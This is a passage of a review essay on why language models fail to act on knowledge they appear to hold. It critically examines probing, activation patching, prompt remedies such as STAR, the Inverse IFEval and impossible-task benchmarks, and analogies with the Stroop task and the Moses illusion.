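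The paper concludes that the model has near-perfect knowledge that current methods cannot bring into its output. But if the probe mostly detects the wording of the cases, the model may have much less knowledge than that.

### Counting apples

In *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs*, Venkatesh (2026) gave small models the word "apple" ten times in a row and asked how many times it appeared. Llama-3.2-1B answered 8 and Llama-3.2-3B answered 14. Yet a probe could predict the right count almost perfectly from the internal vector at the end of the prompt. In the 1B model, its R² was above 0.99 (1 is perfect) at every layer after the input.

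Venkatesh concludes that these models encode the right count and that a late layer overwrites it. But in every prompt used for the probe, the count equaled the number of words in the list, so the probe may have detected the prompt's length, which a model could encode without counting. A list of nine apples and a banana would distinguish the apple count from the length, but Venkatesh did not run the probe on that list. Qwen2.5-3B, which had correctly counted ten apples, also answered 10 here, as it would if it relied on the list's length.

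The logit lens doesn't show a correct count being overwritten in the 1B model either. Just before layer 14, the most likely number was 12, and that layer's feed-forward part changed it to 8. The number before layer 14 was 12 for every tested list of 8 to 15 words, so it was correct only for lists of 12 words.

A better test is to remove the late layer's contribution and see what the model answers. Venkatesh did this at layer 14 of the 1B model and layer 26 of the 3B model, by setting the feed-forward part's output to zero or replacing it with its average on lists of different words.

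| Apples | 1B, unchanged | 1B, set to zero | 3B, set to zero | 3B, replaced by average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8 | 7 | 8 | 8 |
| 9 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 9 |
| 10 | 8 | 8 | 14 | 11 |
| 11 | 8 | 8 | 10 | 11 |
| 12 | 8 | 16 | 14 | 13 |
| 15 | 8 | 16 | 14 | 14 |

In the 1B model, the removal corrected no wrong answers and made the one right answer wrong. The 3B results are much better evidence of a suppressed count. With the average in place, the model's answers followed the length of the list and were off by at most one, whereas the unchanged model had answered 14 for lists of 10, 11 and 12.

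The 3B model's error on ten apples is also unlikely to come from an inability to count them. It answered correctly when Venkatesh separated the words with commas or line breaks, or asked "How many times does the word 'apple' appear" instead of telling it to count. Something about the combination of the original wording and format produced the wrong number.

### When every example has the same label

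*In-Context Fixation* (Liu, 2026) reports a right answer that appears in a model's middle layers and then disappears. The prompts contained eight short descriptions, each followed by a label, and then a new description such as "barks, fetches sticks". When all eight labels were "cat", Pythia-1B and Llama-3.2-1B never ranked "dog" above "cat" for a description of a dog. With a balanced mix of labels, Pythia-1B did so 56% of the time and Llama-3.2-1B did so 51% of the time.

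These are base models with no instruction training, and the prompts contain no instruction to break. A reader could reasonably infer from eight identical labels that the answer is always "cat". Liu argues against this reading with another experiment that used a mixture of five nonsense words as labels. "Dog" still got a probability below 0.2%, and the nonsense words together got between 42% and 67%, as if the labels were a list of permitted answers.

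In Llama-3.2-1B, the logit lens, which compared only "dog" with "cat", ranked "dog" higher almost every time at layers 9 to 11, even when all the labels were "cat". By layer 14 it never did. Liu concludes that the model computed the right answer and then overrode it. But these tests used only descriptions of dogs, so the result would look the same if the middle layers tended to favour "dog" whatever the description. Liu notes that the lens can be biased but argues that comparing the two sets of labels controls for this. The comparison doesn't rule out a fixed preference for "dog", since the lens scored close to 100% with both sets. Testing for that preference would require running the lens on descriptions of cats.

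Liu used activation patching to test which layers cause the failure. In Pythia-1B, Liu copied the attention outputs of layers 7, 10 and 11 from a run with balanced labels into the run where every label was "cat". The average probability of "dog" rose from 0.048 to 0.431, close to the 0.443 it had with balanced labels. Liu reports this as a 98.4% recovery. A similar experiment with five layers of Llama recovered 89%.

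The patching shows that the labels influence the answer through these layers, but not that "dog" was already present and suppressed. The copied activity came from a run on the same description, so it could have supplied the support for "dog". Removing the parts that promote "cat" is a more direct test of suppression. When Liu set the output of the two most influential attention heads (separate units within the attention part) to zero, the probability of "dog" stayed near zero. Liu suggests that other heads took over their role. That is possible, but if so, the experiment cannot confirm that the original two were suppressing the right answer.

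### Predicting whether a model will follow an instruction

A probe can also predict whether a model will follow an instruction before the model starts to reply. Heo, Heinze-Deml and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs know internally when they follow or do not follow instructions?*, combined simple instructions, such as avoiding certain keywords, with tasks such as writing a CV. They trained probes on an internal vector from each of four small models, taken just before the reply began. The probes worked on new tasks but not on new types of instruction, so the researchers did not find one general signal of compliance.

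Steering the models along the direction found by the probe raised their success rates by 2 to 6 percentage points, for example from 58% to 64% in Mistral-7B. Random changes lowered the rates. The direction therefore has some causal effect, but most failures remained after steering.

Heo and colleagues tested what the direction represents by taking 20 prompts that forbade certain keywords and changing the task's familiarity, the instruction's difficulty or the phrasing. Of these changes, rephrasing shifted the model's internal vector most closely along the direction. If a lack of ability caused most of the failures, we would expect difficulty to matter more. But this analysis covered only one type of instruction in two versions of Llama 2, and it compared internal vectors without measuring how often the models followed the altered prompts.

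The researchers suggest that models may be able to predict whether they will succeed. The evidence doesn't establish this, because a probe could predict failure from an awkward phrase in the prompt without the model representing that it was about to fail.

Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Choose Sides*, controlled for this kind of clue. They gave models conflicting instructions from the developer and the user, such as to answer in JSON (a data format) or in plain prose. Llama-3.1-8B followed the developer in only 10% of conflicts, although it followed nearly all the instructions when they did not conflict. A probe of the model's internal activity predicted which side would win with 97% accuracy. A classifier that saw only which instructions were in conflict, which side gave each one and how they were worded reached 80%, so the internal activity added 17 points.

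In tests on four of the conflicts, steering Llama along the direction that best separated the two outcomes raised the share of replies that followed the developer from 13.2% to only 15.6%. Steering along the average of four weaker probes, each trained on one conflict, raised it to 53%. The researchers counted only coherent replies, which was necessary because in one setting 98.3% of the replies were repetitive loops. The 53% result shows that Llama could often carry out the instruction it normally failed to follow.

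### From a readable instruction to one that drives the answer

An instruction may be readable inside a model simply because its words are in the prompt. In the goat puzzle, a probe of the earliest layers could probably distinguish a boat that holds both passengers from one that holds only one, before the model had worked out what either boat allows. *Beyond Linear Decodability* (2026) describes a stricter test for models that act on what they see. For each of 256 scenes, it pairs the same image with several instructions that refer to different objects, so a probe must use information from the instruction to find the target object. Success would show that the model had linked the words to the right object, but not that the link affected its action.

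Finding the answer "one" in a middle layer would be evidence that the model had worked out what the roomy boat allows, as long as "one" did not also appear there for the ordinary puzzle. Even then, the answer might not reach the output. Ruscio and Thompson found that for many wrong answers to factual questions, the right answer was readable inside the model. Raising the right answer's support to the level typical of the model's correct answers was enough, for most of the models, to make its first token the top choice in most failures, but most of the full answers still came out wrong.

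Researchers have to change an instruction, or its internal trace, and measure the effect to show that the instruction drives the output. *Making LLMs Say What They Think* (2026) applies this approach when training a probe. It labels an example as influenced by a hint only if the hint raised the probability of the suggested answer by more than 0.1, so the probe learns to detect influence rather than the presence of a hint. A fixed probability threshold can still miss large shifts in log-odds, as in the study of forbidden words.

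For the goat puzzle, a researcher could replace the internal trace of the roomy boat with that of the small one. If "one" then became less likely in runs where the model had answered "seven", the instruction had been affecting the model's output even when the answer was wrong, as override predicts. Disconnection predicts no change in the probability of "one" or "seven", even if a probe could detect the roomy boat perfectly. The experiment that patched redefined words used much the same method. A lack of change would be harder to interpret than a change. In Qwen, fixing the hazard features changed no answers, but neither did fixing random features, so the experiment could not show whether the model did not use the hazard features or the method was too weak to affect its answers.

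## Which changes make models comply, and what does that show?

In the clinical study, the model still missed most of the hazards it had originally missed after its internal activity was changed. Changing the prompt often works better, and the kind of change that works is evidence of what went wrong.

Suppose a model answers "seven" to the goat puzzle, and the user asks again, adding "State the goal before you answer", which contains nothing about boats. If the model now answers "one", it had all the information it needed the first time and didn't use it. That is evidence that the model could solve the puzzle and could understand the sentence about the boat. If the answer changes only when the user explains that the man and goat can cross together, supplies a tool, or trains the model further, the model probably lacked something it needed. The word "Wait" adds no facts, so the improvement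 it produces suggests that the model had an ability it wasn't using. The reinforcement learning that improved play in the button-pressing games changed the model itself, so it shows what a model can learn rather than what it could already do.

The main weakness of this argument is that a prompt that makes the model write more also lets it do more computation. A model does roughly the same amount of computation for each token. If its reply opens with the number of crossings, it has to work that number out in one pass through its layers. If it writes fifty words first, it gets dozens of extra passes, and each one can use the text so far. The long reply may therefore contain reasoning that the model never did for the short one. A correct long reply shows that the model can reach the right answer, but not that it had already reached that answer when it gave the short reply and discarded it.

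A prompt could also work by replacing one default with another, such as always recommending driving. Researchers therefore still need controls like the coffee shop case, where walking is the right answer.

### Stating the goal before answering

Jo tested six prompts on the car wash question, with the car wash 100 metres away. Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered 20 times under each prompt. The most important component was STAR, a format from job-interview coaching in which the model describes the situation, task, action and result in that order.

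| Prompt | Recommended driving | Median response time |
|---|---|---|
| Question alone | 0 of 20 | 4.6 s |
| Role of expert adviser | 0 of 20 | 7.6 s |
| Role and facts about the user | 6 of 20 | 8.8 s |
| Role and STAR | 17 of 20 | 7.9 s |
| Role, STAR and facts | 19 of 20 | 9.1 s |
| All of these and background notes | 20 of 20 | 8.3 s |

The facts were that the user was at home and had a Honda Civic parked in the driveway. They helped much less than STAR, which said nothing about cars, and a gap of 17 to 6 is unlikely to be due to chance. Jo also attributes the rise from 17 to 19 and then 20 to the added facts and notes, but differences of one or two replies could easily be due to chance.

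The role-only prompt partly answers the objection about computation. Claude took 62% longer with it, nearly as long as with STAR, and never answered correctly. But response times don't show whether Claude wrote the extra text before or after its answer. If it recommended walking in its first sentence and then justified this at length, the extra text came too late to affect the answer. A better control would make the model write the same amount about something irrelevant before it answers.

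The wording of the "Task" step supports Jo's explanation that writing down the goal puts the need for the car into the context. The goal was about the car in all 17 correct replies, as in "Get your car to the car wash", and about the person in the three wrong ones. This evidence is only suggestive, because a model that was already likely to recommend driving might also write a goal about the car.

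In about a tenth of the wrong replies across all the prompts, Claude acknowledged that the car had to be at the car wash but still recommended walking. In one of these, it wrote, "You can drive your car through the wash bay when you arrive". In most of the other wrong replies, Claude treated the question as one about distance and showed no sign of noticing the requirement.

### The same format inside a longer prompt

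In *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning*, Jo (2026) then placed the STAR instruction in the prompt of a working product, an interview coach with over 60 lines of instructions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended driving in 0 of 20 replies with one user profile and 6 of 20 with another. With the ten-line prompt from the first study, it recommended driving in 20 of 20 replies, and in 100 of 100 when Jo repeated the test.

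Jo argues that the long prompt makes the model state a conclusion before it reasons. One reply opened with "Short answer: Walk", went through the four STAR steps, noted that the user had to drive the car to the destination, and then recommended driving. Jo calls the reasoning a rationalization of the first answer, but the reply ended up contradicting that answer rather than justifying it.

That reply also came from a separate manual test. In the 20 scored replies with the first profile, Jo's software found no mention of the need to bring the car. If Claude had reasoned after answering, the requirement should have appeared in at least a few of them. Other parts of the prompt may explain its absence. They told Claude to play a job candidate and to keep most answers to 30 to 60 words, which leaves little room for four steps. The prompt printed in the paper also doesn't include "Point first",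 one of the instructions Jo blames.

The second profile came closer to a knowing-doing gap. Seven of its 20 replies mentioned the requirement, but only two of those clearly recommended driving.

Each study has one author and tests one question on one Claude model, and nearly all of the results rest on 20 replies per prompt. Neither includes an errand where walking is the right choice. Jo also didn't ask Sonnet 4.6 the question on its own, and the model might have answered it correctly without STAR. The first study is still good evidence that Sonnet 4.5 could work out that the car was needed without being told. The second shows that such a remedy can fail in a different prompt, but it doesn't establish why.

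### Asking the model to check whether a task is possible

*Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* tests the same kind of failure on a larger scale. Each of its 1,145 requests is built around something impossible, such as scheduling workers to carry sand in an open funnel, and also gives prices, distances and deadlines. A correct reply points out the problem and declines to do the calculation. Claude Opus 4.7 did best of 12 models at 54.8%, followed by GPT-5.5 at 45.5%. The researchers kept only requests that strong models had failed during development, so these figures don't estimate how often models fail in ordinary use.

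According to the paper, GLM-5.1 complied 86.2% of the time after recognizing the problem, but that figure leaves out every reply in which the model recognized the problem and declined. GLM-5.1 declined in 27.1% of all cases, and in 44.0% it noticed the problem early and carried on. With the refusals included, it carried on in 44.0/(27.1 + 44.0), or 62%, of the cases where it recognized the problem. The same correction lowers the figure for Claude Opus 4.7 from 53% to 20%. These are still substantial gaps between knowing and doing within a single reply.

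The researchers then added a short prompt telling the model to check whether the tools and conditions made the task possible and, if they didn't, to say so and stop. Correct replies rose from 25.9% to 57.4% for GLM-5.1 and from 13.4% to 42.5% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. A stricter prompt, which required a one-sentence verdict before anything else, helped less (43.8% and 32.1%). Under the stricter prompt, GLM-5.1 raised no objection in only 0.2% of replies. Its other failures, apart from any bare refusals, were replies that raised the problem at some point but went on with the task. The prompt had told it to stop, which takes no skill, so inability can't explain these failures.

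Besides reminding the model of what it knows, these prompts add an instruction for handling impossible tasks, which the original requests lacked. Without that instruction, a model that notes the problem and then does the arithmetic is arguably doing what the user asked. The test also contains only impossible requests, so a model that rejected everything would get a perfect score.

The paper concludes that models have the relevant knowledge but suppress it. Its evidence is that four models answered correctly more than 90% of the time when asked directly whether the impossible step was feasible. But the researchers asked only about cases where the model had already noticed the problem. To show that models also had the knowledge but did not use it in the other failures, the researchers would have needed to ask about the replies that raised no objection.

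### Instructions that go against training

IFEval is a widely used test of ordinary instructions, such as writing without commas. *Inverse IFEval* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,012 instructions that oppose what instruction training usually rewards, half in English and half in Chinese. The table lists the eight categories and the scores of two versions of Qwen3-235B, averaged over both languages.

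| Category | Example | No chain of thought | Chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question correction | A multiple-choice question with no correct option | 40 | 11 |
| Intentional textual flaws | One typo in the first sentence, two in the second, three in the third | 31 | 64 |
| Code without comments | A database command with no comments | 78 | 81 |
| Counter-conventional formatting | Ten pieces of advice without a list or paragraph breaks | 30 | 63 |
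| Deliberately incorrect answers | Ten easy questions, with exactly five right answers | 21 | 77 |
| Instructional induction | A standard-looking problem with a trivial answer | 52 | 52 |
| Mid-turn instruction modification | A request that the user withdraws and replaces in the same message | 57 | 73 |
| Counterfactual answering | A question to answer only from a text containing a false claim | 51 | 68 |

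Overall, the Qwen version with a chain of thought scored 62 and the one without scored 42. OpenAI's o3 scored highest of all the models, at about 76. Zhang and colleagues suggest that thinking first lets a model interpret the odd instruction, plan, and correct a draft, but they didn't test these mechanisms. The largest gain came on a task that requires keeping count of right and wrong answers. Extra computation could explain that gain even if the model's tendency to answer correctly stayed just as strong. The two Qwen versions also appear to differ in training, so the chain of thought may not account for the whole difference.

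Question correction is the exception, and the smaller Qwen3-30B shows the same drop, from 31 to 14. One question asked for the weight of an empty cup and offered 25, 35, 45 or 55 grams. Claude Opus 4 correctly calculated 75 grams, wrote that the problem might be faulty, and then chose 45 as "a reasonable middle value". It had no instruction to report faulty questions, and a multiple-choice question requires choosing an option, so this failure is closer to that of the code models that followed a bad diagnosis than to disobedience.

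Instructional induction is the most similar to the altered puzzles. One prompt contains a car's weight (1,500 kg), details about its speed and air resistance, and a question about how much it weighs. Claude worked through the equations of motion and answered 91 kg.

When Zhang and colleagues took the best of 32 attempts at each item, four of the five models they tried scored close to 90 or above. They take this as a sign that the models are able to do the tasks. This standard is generous because a model that succeeds in only 7% of independent attempts will succeed at least once in 32 about 90% of the time. The result shows that the models can produce the right response, but that response could still be quite unlikely on any single attempt.

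The study also assumes that all models have the same habits. *ReFormBench* (2026) avoids this assumption by first recording how each model formats its answer when given no constraints, then asking for a different format.

### Larger and newer models

On Inverse IFEval, a chain of thought raised scores more than a larger model size did. Without one, Qwen3-30B scored 31 and Qwen3-235B scored 42, while the 30B version with a chain of thought scored 55.

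For newer models, ByteDance Seed's *Seed1.8 Model Card* (2026) reports scores of 80.6 for Gemini 3 Pro, 80.3 for Seed1.8, 78.9 for GPT-5, 75.3 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 70.2 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. ByteDance researchers also helped write the test, which is a reason for caution about Seed1.8's score. GPT-5 scored about four points higher in the model card than in the original study, so small differences between the two sets of results mean little. The five-point gain from Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3 Pro is more reliable because both scores come from the same table.

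Newer models do not always do better on the impossible requests. Claude Opus improved from 44.5% in version 4.6 to 54.8% in version 4.7, but DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 14.4%, compared with 23.8% for the older DeepSeek-R1. The researchers had used R1, among other models, to find hard items, which should have put it at a disadvantage.

Comparisons across sizes are hard to interpret because larger models are also better at the tasks themselves. *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following* (2026), a study of small models, deals with this by counting only items that a model gets right under the standard instruction:

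failure rate = P(gives the standard answer when told to deviate | right under the standard instruction).

This controls for ability at the ordinary task, but not for whether the model understood the unusual instruction. A model that responded to that instruction with nonsense would also count as having complied.

### Where longer reasoning helps and where it hurts

*When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts* (Senthil Kumar, 2026) provides the cleanest test of longer reasoning because it keeps the model and the prompt the same. It ran the 541 prompts of the original IFEval on five Qwen3 models, with the chain of thought on and off. Turning it on lowered the scores by only 0.6 to 3.5 points, but between 10% and 20% of the prompts changed from pass to fail or the reverse. Some of these changes may be ordinary instability, since the study doesn't report how many results would flip after a minor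 change such as a trivial rewording.

Qwen3's success rates rose by 5.3 points on constraints that require counting or coordinating parts of the answer, and fell by 8.5 on those that require an exact form, where one stray comma means failure. Senthil Kumar sorted the constraints partly by these results, so the contrast was bound to appear in Qwen3. But it also appeared in all four models of another family, Hunyuan, which gained 11 to 20 points on the first group and lost 5 to 10 on the second. Much of Qwen3's loss came from changes in the length of the final answer. Among pairs of answers of similar length, the loss was about 2 points.

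Across all these tests, longer reasoning seems to help most when a model has to count, plan or recheck its work, as when Qwen3-32B recovered from errors in its own text. It tends to hurt when the right response is short and exact, or when the model should take a trivial puzzle literally or reject a faulty question. In those cases the model doesn't need more computation, and a longer chain gives it more chances to return to the familiar reading. There are exceptions, such as Gemini 2.5 Flash on the altered puzzles.

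A model that writes about a rule may also still break it. Senthil Kumar used a search model to score how relevant each chain of thought was to the constraint. For the counting and coordinating constraints, that score had almost no correlation with success (0.02). The measure is crude, since using a different similarity score changed the correlation for the exact-form constraints from −0.05 to 0.21. But for the counting and coordinating constraints, average relevance was highest on prompts where the model failed with its chain of thought on and passed with it off.

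## Do people fail in the same way on Stroop tasks and semantic illusions?

Researchers often compare models' failures with two human mistakes that also look like a knowing-doing gap. In the Stroop task, people have to name the ink colour of a word that spells a different colour. In the Moses illusion, people answer a question about Moses and the ark as if it were about Noah.

### Naming the ink

In the task John Ridley Stroop published in 1935, a participant sees, for example, the word "red" in blue ink and has to say "blue". People are slower and make more errors when the word and the ink color conflict, according to *How the Stroop Effect Arises from Optimal Response Times* (2025). Psychologists usually measure the effect in time. *The role of inhibitory control in garden-path sentence processing* (2024), for instance, calculates it as the difference in reaction time between conflicting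 and matching trials.

People get most Stroop trials right even when the word and the ink color conflict. *CogBattery* (Hou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses the records of 521 people, whose accuracy fell from 97.6% on matching trials to 92.5% on conflicting ones. Someone who thought the task was to read the words would have got every conflicting trial wrong, so these people understood the instruction and were using it. They were also slower on the conflicting trials they got right, which shows that the word was still competing with the ink color.

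Jonathan Cohen and colleagues built a computer model of this competition in 1990. It has one pathway from the written word to the answer and another from the ink colour. Adults have practised reading far more than naming colours, so the word pathway has stronger connections. The instruction to name the ink colour makes the colour pathway more responsive during the task, but it doesn't shut off the word pathway.

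Suppose that, with this help, the blue ink adds 5 units of support for "blue" at each step and the word "red" adds 3 units for "red". The person speaks when one answer leads by 20 units. Without a competing word, "blue" reaches that lead in 4 steps. With the word "red", the lead grows by only 2 units per step, so the person still answers correctly but takes 10 steps. Errors happen when random fluctuations occasionally put "red" 20 units ahead first.

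### The Stroop task in text

Hou and colleagues gave text versions of 13 psychological tasks to 54 open models with 0.36 to 141 billion parameters. In their Stroop task, a written label stated the colour instead of ink showing it, and the model had to name that colour and ignore the word.

| | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Correct when word and colour match | 97.6% | 92.6% |
| Correct when they conflict | 92.5% | 55.5% |
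| Answered with the word when they conflict | 4.2% | 37.6% |

On conflicting trials, the models name the written word in about 84% of their errors, so most of these errors are not random. People do so in 56% of theirs. With three colours, a person who picked a wrong answer at random would name the word half the time, so the human errors are less clearly due to reading.

The nine models with at least 27 billion parameters performed much more like people. They answered with the word 8.9 percentage points more often than people did, compared with 33.4 points for all 54 models. Conflict raised their error rate by 4.3 points more than it raised people's, with an uncertainty range of −3.1 to 14.2, so on average they may be no more distractible than people. Only three of the nine were more affected by conflict than people were. But Hou and colleagues did not find a reliable decline in interference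 with size across all the models, so the difference could be due to other features of these nine models.

The study has no proper knowledge check for this task. In one analysis, the researchers kept only the models that beat chance on matching trials, which 51 of the 54 did. As they point out, a model can pass that test by reading the words. A model that mistook the task for word reading would get every matching trial right and every conflicting trial wrong. In the extreme case, the average of 37.6% could come from about 20 models that always read the word and 34 that never do. No single model would then show the mixture of right answers and interference that people show. Looking at each model's scores and asking it what it had to name would help to settle this.

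### What the text version leaves out

In the original Stroop task, people have to put a name to the ink colour they see. The text version contains two colour words, and the model has to repeat the one specified in the instruction. People have more practice at reading words than at naming colours, which has no obvious equivalent in the text version. A model might answer with the wrong word because it has mixed up the two, rather than because reading is its stronger habit.

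Hou and colleagues acknowledge that no people took the text versions. Someone with unlimited time who read "Word: red. Colour: blue" would probably make almost no mistakes. The 92.5% figure comes from people responding to real colours under time pressure, so it is probably too low a standard for the models.

Without timing, the test also misses the main effect in people, a delay before a correct answer. A conflict can't delay a model's one-word answer, because each token takes about the same amount of computation. It can lower the probability of the right answer, but Hou and colleagues always took the most likely response, so a model that gives "blue" a probability of 0.51 gets the same score as one that gives it 0.99. Wang's test with redefined words, in which "doctor" meant "forest", did measure this kind of interference.

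Models that accept images can take the Stroop test with real coloured words. *Feature Competition and Its Representational Origins in Vision Language Models* (2026) used 100 images, 90 of them with a conflict, and most of its models often gave the written word instead of the ink colour. However, the paper deliberately used a question that could be read either way, "What color is the word in this image?", so a model that answered with the word had not necessarily broken any instruction. The paper compares this with the ambiguity people face in the classic task, but people in that task are normally told explicitly to name the ink colour.

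*Conflict Adaptation in Vision-Language Models* (2025) has a better design for this purpose. It tested 13 open models on naming the ink colours of two words, with the added instruction "Do not read what the words say". It also measured the log-probability of the correct second colour, which can reveal interference even when the model answers correctly.

### Ignoring the neighbours

The flanker task creates a similar conflict without colours. Participants respond to the middle symbol in a row and ignore those on either side. De Langis, Park and colleagues (2025) gave a text version to six open models with 7 to 72 billion parameters in *A Framework for Robust Cognitive Evaluation of LLMs*, later retitled *Strong memory, weak control*. The models had to answer A if the middle letter was X or C, and L if it was B or V. All the letters in "XXCXX" call for A, but in "BBCBB" the middle letter calls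 for A and the others call for L.

The models were almost perfect when the letters agreed. When the letters conflicted, accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%, compared with about 93% to 96% for people in earlier studies. A model that always followed the outer letters would have scored 0%, and one that picked a letter at random from the row of five to eleven would have scored between 9% and 20%. The middle letter therefore probably had some influence, although there were only two possible answers, so a model that guessed whenever the letters conflicted would also have scored about 50%.

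De Langis and colleagues suggest that the models had trouble ignoring the outer letters, but they note that the models may instead have had trouble with the idea of the centre, which would be inability rather than competition. A token can contain several letters, which makes it harder for a model to find the middle one. Asking the models to copy out the middle letter would test this. One result does point to competition. Even when the models answered correctly, they gave the right answer a lower probability if the other letters conflicted with it. This lower probability is the closest equivalent to people's slower responses.

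Hou and colleagues used arrows instead of letters. Conflicting arrows raised the models' error rate by 12.5 points and people's by 5.9, a difference within the margin of error. But even when all the arrows pointed the same way, only 18 of the 54 models beat chance, so the test can't measure distraction in the other 36. In the 18 that beat chance, conflicting arrows raised the error rate by about 32 points more than they did in people.

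### How many animals did Moses take?

Erickson and Mattson described the Moses illusion in 1981. They asked people how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark. Many answered "two", although they knew the ark was Noah's. According to *Moses, money, and multiple-choice*, people gave the familiar answer 52.3% of the time on four such questions, even though the researchers had warned them that some questions might be distorted.

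That warning makes the illusion relevant to instructions as well as facts. The participants could presumably have repeated the warning, and they knew enough to act on it. They failed because they didn't notice that the question was distorted.

Erickson and Mattson then turned the question into a statement that began with Moses, and asked people whether it was true. The error rate fell to 26.5%. Putting the name first may have drawn attention to it, but people were also judging a statement instead of answering a question, so the result doesn't show which change helped.

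According to the partial-matching account of the illusion, people compare a question with what they remember and accept it if enough of it fits, without checking every detail. Suppose a name passes if it shares at least three of four features with Noah: being an Old Testament figure, leading others, receiving commands from God and building the ark. Moses has the first three, so he passes. Goldilocks has none, so people would notice the error immediately. *Bilinguals are better than monolinguals in detecting manipulative discourse* gives a similar explanation, in which people settle for an incomplete reading that is "good enough" to produce an automatic answer.

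If this is right, people should miss a wrong word more often when it resembles the correct one, and they do. Cai, Duan and colleagues (2023), in *Do large language models resemble humans in language use?*, give the example of a question about the comic strip in which Snoopy, a dog, appears. People are more likely to miss the error if the question calls Snoopy a cat than if it calls him a mouse. They can also miss a wrong word because it sounds like the correct one, according to an article about the illusion in Pacific Standard magazine.

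### Semantic illusions in language models

Semantic illusions are questions that contain a false assumption. Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski (2022) tested 50 new ones in *Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models*, a study they later extended to GPT-4. One was about where on their bodies whales have their gills, though whales have none. Another was about which artist designed the Sagrada Familia in Madrid, though it is in Barcelona.

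| | Gave the expected wrong answer | Pointed out the error |
|---|---|---|
| People | 64% | 26% |
| GPT-3 (davinci-003) | 72% | 18% |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | not stated | 74% |
| GPT-4 | not stated | 88% |

The researchers checked that the models had the relevant knowledge. If a model answered "Antoni Gaudí", they reset it and asked where the Sagrada Familia was. They counted the first answer as an illusion only if the model then got the location right. They describe no such check for people, so the 64% may include some who didn't know where the church was. People may therefore have been less prone to the illusion than the comparison suggests.

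Adding "Think carefully and check the question for invalid assumptions" raised GPT-3's share of correct answers from 18% to 54%, so the model evidently had much of the knowledge it needed. But the added sentence also implied that objecting was acceptable, so GPT-3's earlier answers don't prove that it missed the error. Hagendorff and colleagues ask whether a model should correct every small mistake or keep the conversation going. A user who writes "Madrid" by accident probably still wants to know who the architect was.

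Cai and colleagues removed some of that doubt by telling models to say "wrong" if they detected an error. They used questions with a correct word, a close substitute or a distant one, and ran each question 1,000 times. A January 2023 version of ChatGPT reported 13% of the errors with close substitutes and 17% with distant ones. The researchers describe this as a humanlike tendency, but the difference was no longer significant after they removed questions printed in earlier papers. The open model Vicuna reported only about 2% of errors of either kind. That is hard to call an illusion, because the study did not separately check whether the models knew the facts.

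Early ChatGPT pointed out 74% of the errors in one of the two studies and at most 17% in the other. The questions and instructions differed, and the model versions may have too, so neither figure is a good estimate of how often it pointed out errors in general.

Other sentences that fool people did not reliably fool early language models. For example, "More people have been to Russia than I have" sounds fine at first but has no clear meaning. Zhang, Gibson and Davis (2023), in *Can Language Models Be Tricked by Language Illusions?*, compared the probabilities that four models, including GPT-3, gave to such sentences and to similar ones that people clearly accept or reject. No model matched human judgements consistently. For sentences like the Russia example, only BERT and RoBERTa rated the misleading sentences above the clearly bad ones, and only on one of two measures. A model that answers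 "two" to the Moses question may therefore not be processing sentences in the shallow way that people do.

### Newer tests

The original Moses question is no longer a good test because it is so famous that a model trained on the web has probably seen the correction. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) says that early or smaller models often answered "two" because they matched the question to a learned pattern. A model that replies that the ark was Noah's could also be giving a memorized answer.

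In *LLMs Struggle to Reject False Presuppositions when Misinformation Stakes are High*, Sieker, Lachenmaier and Zarrieß (2025) wrote their own questions instead of using famous ones. Their 1,104 German questions assumed that a politician had done something at another party's conference, such as holding a language course. GPT-4o rejected the false assumption in 84% of its replies and Mistral-7B in 2.4%. For Llama-3-8B, the paper's text gives 50%, but its table gives 15.6%, which makes the three categories add up to 100%.

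These results show that small models accept many false assumptions, but not that they do so even when they have the correct information. The researchers didn't ask the models separately which party each politician belonged to, and a small model may have lacked that information. They also didn't test people, although they expected people to reject the questions directly.

In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) base a class of errors on the Moses illusion. They call a confident wrong answer a semantic illusion if the same model answers correctly after a rewording that keeps the meaning, a change of instruction or a change in how the software picks tokens. If no such change leads the model to answer correctly or express uncertainty, they call the error a confabulation.

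This definition requires only one success. For the typical semantic illusion, a Gemma model answered only 17% of 30 rewordings correctly, and a Llama model answered 13% correctly. Some of these successes may be lucky guesses, as with the best-of-32 scores on Inverse IFEval.

Kim and colleagues report that methods for correcting errors work far better on semantic illusions than on confabulations. The finding is useful, but their definition of a semantic illusion makes it likely, because it selects errors that a small change can fix. The definition also doesn't require the question to contain a false detail, so an ordinary factual question can produce a "semantic illusion" if the model gets it wrong in one wording and right in another, even though it contains nothing to overlook.

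### Competing with the default or missing the change

In the Stroop task, people perceive the ink colour correctly and use the instruction, but the word competes for the response. This makes the task a good analogy for override. The language model that changed "permanently infertile" rabbits to "temporarily infertile" ones is a plausible case of override, since it processed the condition and then favoured the familiar puzzle.

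In the Moses illusion, people don't notice the conflict, and "two" is the right answer to the question they think they are answering. This failure is closer to disconnection, because they can state the relevant fact when asked but don't use it to reject the question. A model that gives the famous answer to an altered puzzle without mentioning the change may be failing in the same way, although the omission doesn't prove that the model failed to detect the change.

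Semantic illusions match disconnection imperfectly. People notice a distant substitute more often than a close one, so the wrong word must enter the comparison to some extent. In a language model, replacing "Noah" with "Moses" might slightly lower the probability of "two" without changing the answer, whereas strict disconnection predicts no change in that probability. Measuring the log-odds of "two" with close and distant substitutes would show whether a model's failure also depends on how close the substitute is.

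The two accounts also predict different remedies. Drawing attention to the name should prevent many Moses errors, since people already know whose ark it was. Reminding people to name the ink color should help much less in the Stroop task, because they are already trying to do so. GPT-3's improvement after a prompt to check for invalid assumptions fits the Moses pattern better, though the prompt also encouraged the model to object.

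A single model can show both patterns. On the impossible requests in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, GLM-5.1 often noticed the problem early and carried on, which resembles a Stroop error more than a semantic illusion. In other replies it raised no objection, much as people answer the Moses question without objecting. Calling all of these failures "human-like" would hide the difference between them. Hou and colleagues also warn that a model can show an effect in the same direction as people while making different errors.

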